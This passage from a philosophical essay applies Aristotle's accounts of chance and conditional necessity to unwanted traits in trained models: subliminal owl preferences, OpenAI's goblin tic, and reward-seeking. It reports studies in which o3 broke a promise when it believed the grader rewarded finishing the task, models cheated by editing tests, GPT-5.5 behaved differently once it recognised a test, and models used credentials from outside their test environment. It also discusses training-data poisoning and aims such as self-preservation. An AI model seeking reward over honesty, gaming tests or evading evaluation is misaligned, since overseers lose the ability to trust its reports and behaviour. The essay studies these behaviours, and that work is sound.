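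Aristotle's advice to seek the most precise cause fits both investigations. A more precise explanation of the student's liking for owls is that it trained on lists of numbers produced by a model with the same starting weights and a liking for owls. This explains why the student came to prefer owls and not some other animal, and why a student with different starting weights usually would not. Saying only that the student likes owls because it trained on numbers is like saying that a flute-player built the house, since numbers as such do not make a model like owls.

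The lists would have the same effect if someone copied them out by hand, because the training program receives only the digits. The origin of the lists explains how a certain pattern got into them, and that pattern changes the student. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the places where the teacher and an ordinary copy of the model would choose different digits, and found that it disappeared when they left those digits out of the training. The shared starting weights are still part of the explanation, because the effect depends on how the student's own predictions differ from the teacher's.

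Aristotle distinguishes general causes from particular ones, and this case has both. The general cause is that student models share starting weights with their teachers, which is why they pick up their teachers' preferences. The particular cause of this student's preference for owls is the digits its teacher generated.

The goblin habit became noticeable with the launch of GPT-5.1, but that timing did not explain why it arose. The Nerdy personality was a closer cause, but removing it only partly solved the problem. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped in one version of GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had started training before finding the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures unless they were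 "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

The best candidate for the proper cause is the reward, described as a score that favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI has since removed it and filtered the creature words out of the training data. It does not report training two models that differed only in this reward, so the evidence is weaker than in the experiments that removed translations and retrained. Still, the concentration of creature words in Nerdy answers and the bias in the scores both support this explanation.

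The reward can also be described as a score for playfulness, as the trainers intended. Under that description it is the proper cause of a playful style, and the goblins are incidental to that style. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.6 that nothing incidental is prior to what is a cause in its own right. He is answering people who thought that the heavens arose spontaneously, and he replies that even if they did, mind and nature would be prior causes. His principle also gives engineers a reason to look beyond the explanation "it came with the new model", because something about that model must have caused the habit.

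### Whether an unwanted habit can be chance

OpenAI did not want more goblins, but they meet Aristotle's test because people could aim at such a result. This distinguishes them from a mere accident like the rusty nail. The maker of a fantasy game might like a chatbot that talks about goblins, and OpenAI's own post includes a command for Codex users who want the creatures back.

The preference for owls passes the test more easily. Nief and colleagues also found the effect, though less cleanly, with preferences for bands and trees, and they warn that an attacker could use it to tamper with training data. A carmaker, for example, might pay to make a model prefer its brand.

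But the test may now be too easy to pass. In *Aristotelian Chance*, Linne quotes Lennox's summary of the chapters, according to which chance processes "might have been due to thought or nature". If any conceivable thought counts, hardly any accident would fail the test and be a mere accident. Even finding a rusty nail would pass, because a collector of old ironwork might dig for one.

A stricter test would require that the person in the story would have chosen the result. The man in the market would have gone there for the money if he had known, whereas OpenAI got rid of the goblins once it understood them. But this test would exclude bad luck, since people do not normally choose misfortunes for themselves. A better test is whether people ordinarily pursue that kind of result, to help or to harm. People do try to injure enemies and to make customers prefer one product to another, but they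 do not ordinarily try to mention pigeons too often.

Alexander of Aphrodisias gives examples of things that people do for no purpose, such as twiddling toothpicks and pulling one's hair (quoted in Alberto Ross, 2016, *Causality, Nature and Fate in Alexander of Aphrodisias*). A verbal tic seems to be the same sort of thing. The goblins are therefore not chance, if a chance result must be something people ordinarily pursue.

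The creature metaphors are not an accident either, because an accident has to be exceptional, and we should expect a reward that favours these metaphors to produce more of them. Their growing frequency from one release to the next is weaker evidence of regularity than it seems, since OpenAI's models are not independent of one another and the company may have trained later ones on text from earlier ones.

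The habit is therefore a regular result that serves no end, but calling it a "by-product of matter" misidentifies its source, which is the reward, a part of the trainers' instrument. Similarly, a chisel with a nicked edge leaves the same scratch on every statue, and the scratch comes from neither the marble nor the sculptor's knowledge of statues. If the sculptor wanted a smooth surface, the scratch is a failure of art. The goblins are also a failure of art, at least in answers to people who never asked for a playful model.

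The owl case calls for a different verdict, which depends on who trains the model. Suppose an engineer wants a model to continue lists of numbers and borrows some lists from a colleague, without knowing that the colleague's model loves owls. The outcome is hard to predict. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1, another model with public weights, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer to Qwen at any rank. Differences between sets of lists from the same kind of teacher also mattered more than the random seed used to train the student. If the engineer's model comes to like owls, the result is best described as luck, good or bad.

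For an engineer who always borrows such lists and always uses settings that pass the preference on, the preference is a regular by-product. Nief and colleagues were trying to produce it, so for them it is closer to a product of art. By Aristotle's strict standard, though, they have experience but not yet art, because they know that rank 64 suits owls and rank 8 suits cats but don't know why.

### Whether "incidental" only means "unexplained"

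One could object that every result people call incidental may just be one that nobody has explained yet. The goblins looked like a coincidence until OpenAI investigated and found a cause.

In *Physics* II.4, Aristotle mentions people with a similar opinion, who believe that chance is a cause but a divine and mysterious one, inscrutable to humans. He partly agrees in the next chapter. Chance seems inscrutable because its possible causes are innumerable, as any number of errands might have taken the man to the market. The obscurity is therefore a consequence of chance rather than its definition. Likewise, a reward for playfulness might have encouraged puns or pirates instead of goblins. Nobody could have predicted which from the trainers' aim alone, even though the cause was definite.

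Alexander answers the objection more directly in *On Fate*, in a passage that Ross quotes. The digging is the cause of finding the treasure, and the trip to the market is the cause of collecting the debt. Neither cause is obscure, yet both results are lucky, because each man was acting for the sake of something else. Alexander seems closer to the usual view of incidental causes than to Huismann's, since he calls the digging a cause.

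This reply works for trained models. The derivation explains why a student that imitates its teacher's numbers moves towards its teacher's preferences, but an engineer who wanted only the numbers still did not intend to pass on a preference for owls. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins does not mean that the trainers had wanted them. The trainers would have accepted the goblins, as Moonshot accepted some hacking skill, only if they had known about the bias beforehand and kept it anyway.

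The objection does hold for some explanations. Saying that GPT-5.1 caused the goblins reflects ignorance that research can remove. Apparent irregularity can also reflect ignorance. Cloud and colleagues, who used rank 8, found that only four of the animals they tried transferred to Qwen: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. These looked like unexplained exceptions until Nief and colleagues raised the rank and found that eagles, owls and wolves transferred too. The dolphins remain unexplained, and it is too early to say whether they follow a rule.

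Ross points out that Alexander's reply persuades only people who accept that some things happen for the sake of an end. Anyone who recognises only earlier and later states of the world will see no difference between digging to plant a tree and digging to find a treasure. This is a serious weakness in arguments about nature, where the existence of ends is in dispute. It matters much less for training, because it is much harder to deny that OpenAI designed its reward to make a model playful than to deny that teeth grow for the sake of chewing.

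## Reward-seeking learned in reinforcement learning

OpenAI's goblins spread because a training score happened to favour them. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Trainers do not ask for this, but it may help a model score well in almost any kind of reinforcement learning. It is therefore a good case for asking whether the trainers' own goal can require an unwanted trait.

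### Teaching two copies opposite things

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves just like a model that does what they want. In an older experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as going for the coin until someone moved the coin.

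Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the documents for one copy, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The documents for the other copy reversed this. Neither set showed a model acting on the information, so imitation could not explain the results. If each copy then used the marks it believed the grader rewarded, it was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

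The documents had to describe a conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from them that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Four parties make six pairs, so with three styles and two directions they needed 36 fine-tuned models for each saved copy. For a pair that includes the grader, their measure is

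gap = logit(A) − logit(B), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here A is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader favours that style and the other party opposes it, and B is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest copy to the latest in every pair that included the grader. It changed much less in the other pairs, so the later copies had not simply become more responsive to documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

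Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from the formula.

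| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to be dishonest. But it almost stopped breaking the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The model showed a similar pattern when it could falsify reports to regulators.

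They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This suggests that a model can learn something broader than the particular trick, as did Anthropic's experiments, in which cheating led to other misconduct.

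The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the set-up was poor. The result for o3 is fairly convincing, but it is too early to say that reinforcement learning regularly makes models seek reward.

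### Why varied training may favour it

There are theoretical reasons to expect that it often will. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one can predict how a behaviour will spread in reinforcement learning from how common it is beforehand and how much better than average the answers containing it score:

change per batch = learning constant × starting share × average advantage

A behaviour found in 10% of answers therefore at first spreads ten times as fast as an equally advantageous one found in 1%. Beam applies the same idea to the reward itself, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

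A trait can spread during reinforcement learning without helping to earn the reward, if it is correlated with something that does help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a model simple enough for every quantity to be calculated exactly. The reward depended on the quality of the model's actions and not on the trait, but the trait was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Similarly, in Aristotle's example, a builder may also play the flute, but the flute-playing does not help to build the house.

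*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

In an invented example, training lasts 100 rounds, and each round makes every strategy that works in its environment 1.1 times as strong. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts out one-thousandth as strong as any habit suited to a single environment. If there is only one environment, reward-seeking and the habit suited to it both grow in every round, so reward-seeking remains one-thousandth as strong. If there are ten environments that need ten different habits, each habit grows for only ten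 rounds, by a factor of about 2.6. Reward-seeking still grows for all 100 rounds, by a factor of about 13,800, and ends up about five times as strong as each habit.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with an earlier mathematical model of the same question, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can start out very improbable in its model and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. A commenter on the post points out an important assumption, that strengthening a strategy in one environment also strengthens it in the others. If an AI model learned to satisfy each grader separately, varied training would give reward-seeking no advantage.

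If the prediction is right, reward-seeking persists because it earns reward, like other skills that training reinforces, so it is not a chance result of varied training. But the same argument applies to any strategy that works in many environments, including following instructions, provided that graders reward it.

### If there is to be a saw

Aristotle explains in *Physics* II.9 what it means for an end to require something, using the example of a wall. The wall is there to shelter and protect things. It could not exist without suitable materials, but they are not the reason for it, except as its matter. Aristotle is answering people who might suppose that a wall comes about by necessity because heavy things sink and light things rise, so that the stones end up at the bottom, the earth above them and the wood on top.

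Aristotle then considers a saw. Sawing is a kind of dividing that requires teeth of a certain kind, and such teeth must be made of iron, so a working saw must be made of iron. This necessity is conditional because it depends on the saw's purpose. Iron does not have to become a saw, and someone with nothing to cut does not need the iron. Aristotle contrasts this with geometry, where the conclusion follows necessarily from the starting point. For example, given what a straight line is, the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles. In making things, we start from the purpose and reason back to what must come before it.

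*Parts of Animals* I.1 has a similar example that is more useful here. An axe must be hard to split wood, and to be hard it must be made of bronze or iron, but either metal will do. Aristotle also says there that one should explain an animal's parts by showing that it could not exist without them or, failing that, that it is good for the animal to have them. So he recognises that a part can serve an end without being necessary for it.

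### Fourie on imposed ends

Fourie uses conditional necessity to explain why AI systems might acquire aims that nobody gave them. Fourie treats these systems as artefacts, which have only the ends that people impose on them. Whatever a system needs to reach an imposed end in its environment also becomes necessary, whether or not any designer thought of it. For example, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary.

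The ends may also conflict, because a model's training, the company that deploys it and its users can each impose a different one. A system that people build also has less unity than an animal. A horse cannot become a cow, but people can put an artefact to new uses, and they may see it as malfunctioning even when it works exactly as its structure determines.

Fourie attributes other unwanted aims to accident, and concludes that we should manage both kinds as features of complex artefacts rather than try to eliminate them like software bugs. Aims that the end requires will persist as long as the end and the environment stay the same, and nobody can foresee every accident. Managing these aims includes limiting what a system can do and, in the short term, shortening the period over which it plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or preserve itself.

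Fourie's main examples are resource acquisition, power-seeking and self-preservation, but the argument also applies to reward-seeking. Trainers impose a high score as an end, and a model that tracks what its grader rewards is well placed to achieve it.

### Whether a high score requires reward-seeking

Extended in this way, the argument shows that reward-seeking is useful for scoring well, but nothing so far shows that it is necessary. An axe must be hard, but it need not be made of iron. Similarly, a model must give answers that the grader approves of to score highly, but it does not follow that the model must have the grader in mind. Højmark and colleagues themselves note that a model can consistently earn high rewards without reasoning about reward at all. It might follow instructions, or learn a narrow trick such as skipping difficult tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that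 the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make various other motives plausible.

One way to test whether something is necessary for an end is to try to reach the end without it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that another unwanted tendency, using files or credentials from outside a closed test environment, fell from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with the newer and stronger Mythos 5.2. If doing difficult tasks well had required this tendency, Anthropic could hardly have removed most of it while improving the model. This counts against assuming that every persistent tendency is necessary for the end.

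Tests can fail to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences was a test, and wrote in the users' preferred style for that reason. So a model can score better on a test of an unwanted tendency either because it has less of the tendency or because it recognises that it is being tested.

Fourie's contrast between managing and eliminating is also less sharp than it seems. A conditional necessity disappears when its condition does, so shortening a system's planning period, which Fourie counts as management, would eliminate the need for extra resources in tasks that a model can finish quickly with what it has. Nobody can rule out all accidental aims in advance, but developers can often remove a particular one after finding it. Beam's developers, for example, changed the reward and filtered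 the data, which suppressed unnecessary formatting and a habit of building answers from templates.

Fourie's description of spontaneity also omits one of Aristotle's conditions. Fourie says that spontaneous outcomes happen without being for the sake of anything, and that they *can* look purposeful. For Aristotle, they must be of a kind that someone could aim at. If a model answered an unusual request with 4,000 commas, the outcome would be spontaneous by Fourie's description, but for Aristotle it would be a mere accident, like finding a rusty nail. The omission does little harm to Fourie's own examples, since people certainly aim at money and power. It matters more if one applies the account to unplanned habits in general, many of which serve no purpose that anyone has.

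### A reply on Fourie's behalf

Fourie could reply that necessity holds at a more general level. An axe must be made of some hard material, but it need not be any particular metal. Likewise, a long project requires resources of some kind, though it may not require a model to seize any particular resource. Fourie's wording allows this reading, since he speaks of robust tendencies and enabling conditions rather than one fixed behaviour.

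For reward-seeking, the reply depends on flaws in the graders. Suppose the instructions for thousands of varied tasks leave out part of what the graders check, and each grader checks something different. A model that only follows instructions will lose points on many of the tasks. It could memorise what every grader in training rewards, but that wouldn't tell it what new graders reward. To score as well as possible on new tasks, it has to infer from the available clues what each grader is likely to reward. Under these conditions, something like reward-seeking is close to necessary, and the invented example with ten environments shows how training could produce it.

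This is a good reply, and it changes where the necessity comes from. The trainers wanted a useful model and used the score as a means to it. Tracking the grader is necessary because the score differs from what they wanted. If every grader rewarded exactly what the instructions asked, a model could get full marks by following instructions. Perfect graders are probably unattainable, so Fourie is right that developers will have to manage the problem. But they can reduce it by making the graders more accurate, which would make no sense if the trainers' real end required reward-seeking.

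Better graders may not remove reward-seeking from a model that already has it. A reward-seeker gives an accurate grader the right answers, so training on its scores does not select against reward-seeking. Here too, a trait that does not lower scores may be very hard to remove without being necessary, just as a harmless impurity may stay in a saw for as long as the saw lasts, though the saw does not need it to cut.

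### Required means that nobody chose

Suppose nevertheless that some trait is necessary for an end that trainers impose, and that none of them chose it. Whether the trait belongs to their art depends on whether they know about it. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.2 that a builder must know both the form of a house and its matter, the bricks and beams. So an art includes knowledge of the means its end requires. Its practitioners need not decide on those means each time, because Aristotle says in II.8 that art does not deliberate. A practised smith chooses iron without deliberating, and that choice is still part of his art.

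But a means can be required without being known. For thousands of years, bakers made dough rise by adding a piece of dough from an earlier batch. They knew they needed the old dough, so using it was part of their art. The yeast in it made the new dough rise, although no baker had heard of yeast. The yeast was not there by luck, since nobody could have made bread this way without it. The end explains why the yeast had to be there, but the bakers' knowledge does not. Once people understood what yeast does, bakers could choose and cultivate it, and it became part of the art.

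A required trait that no trainer knows about is likewise a conditionally necessary means but not yet a product of art, and discovering it would make the trainers' art more complete. It also differs from a foreseen by-product, such as the hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can foresee a by-product and wish, without contradiction, that it were absent. But once a company knows that its end requires a certain means, it cannot pursue the end while planning to do without the means.

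The reward-seeking in o3 does not meet this standard, since it was at most useful for the score, and it worked against what OpenAI wanted whenever it led the model to break a promise. If it turns out to be regular, it is best classed with the goblins, as a by-product of the trainers' instrument, and in a model that was supposed to be honest it is also a failure of art. However, trainers who knew that only a dishonest model could get full marks from their grader, and who kept demanding full marks, would have chosen dishonesty along with their end, because the end required it.
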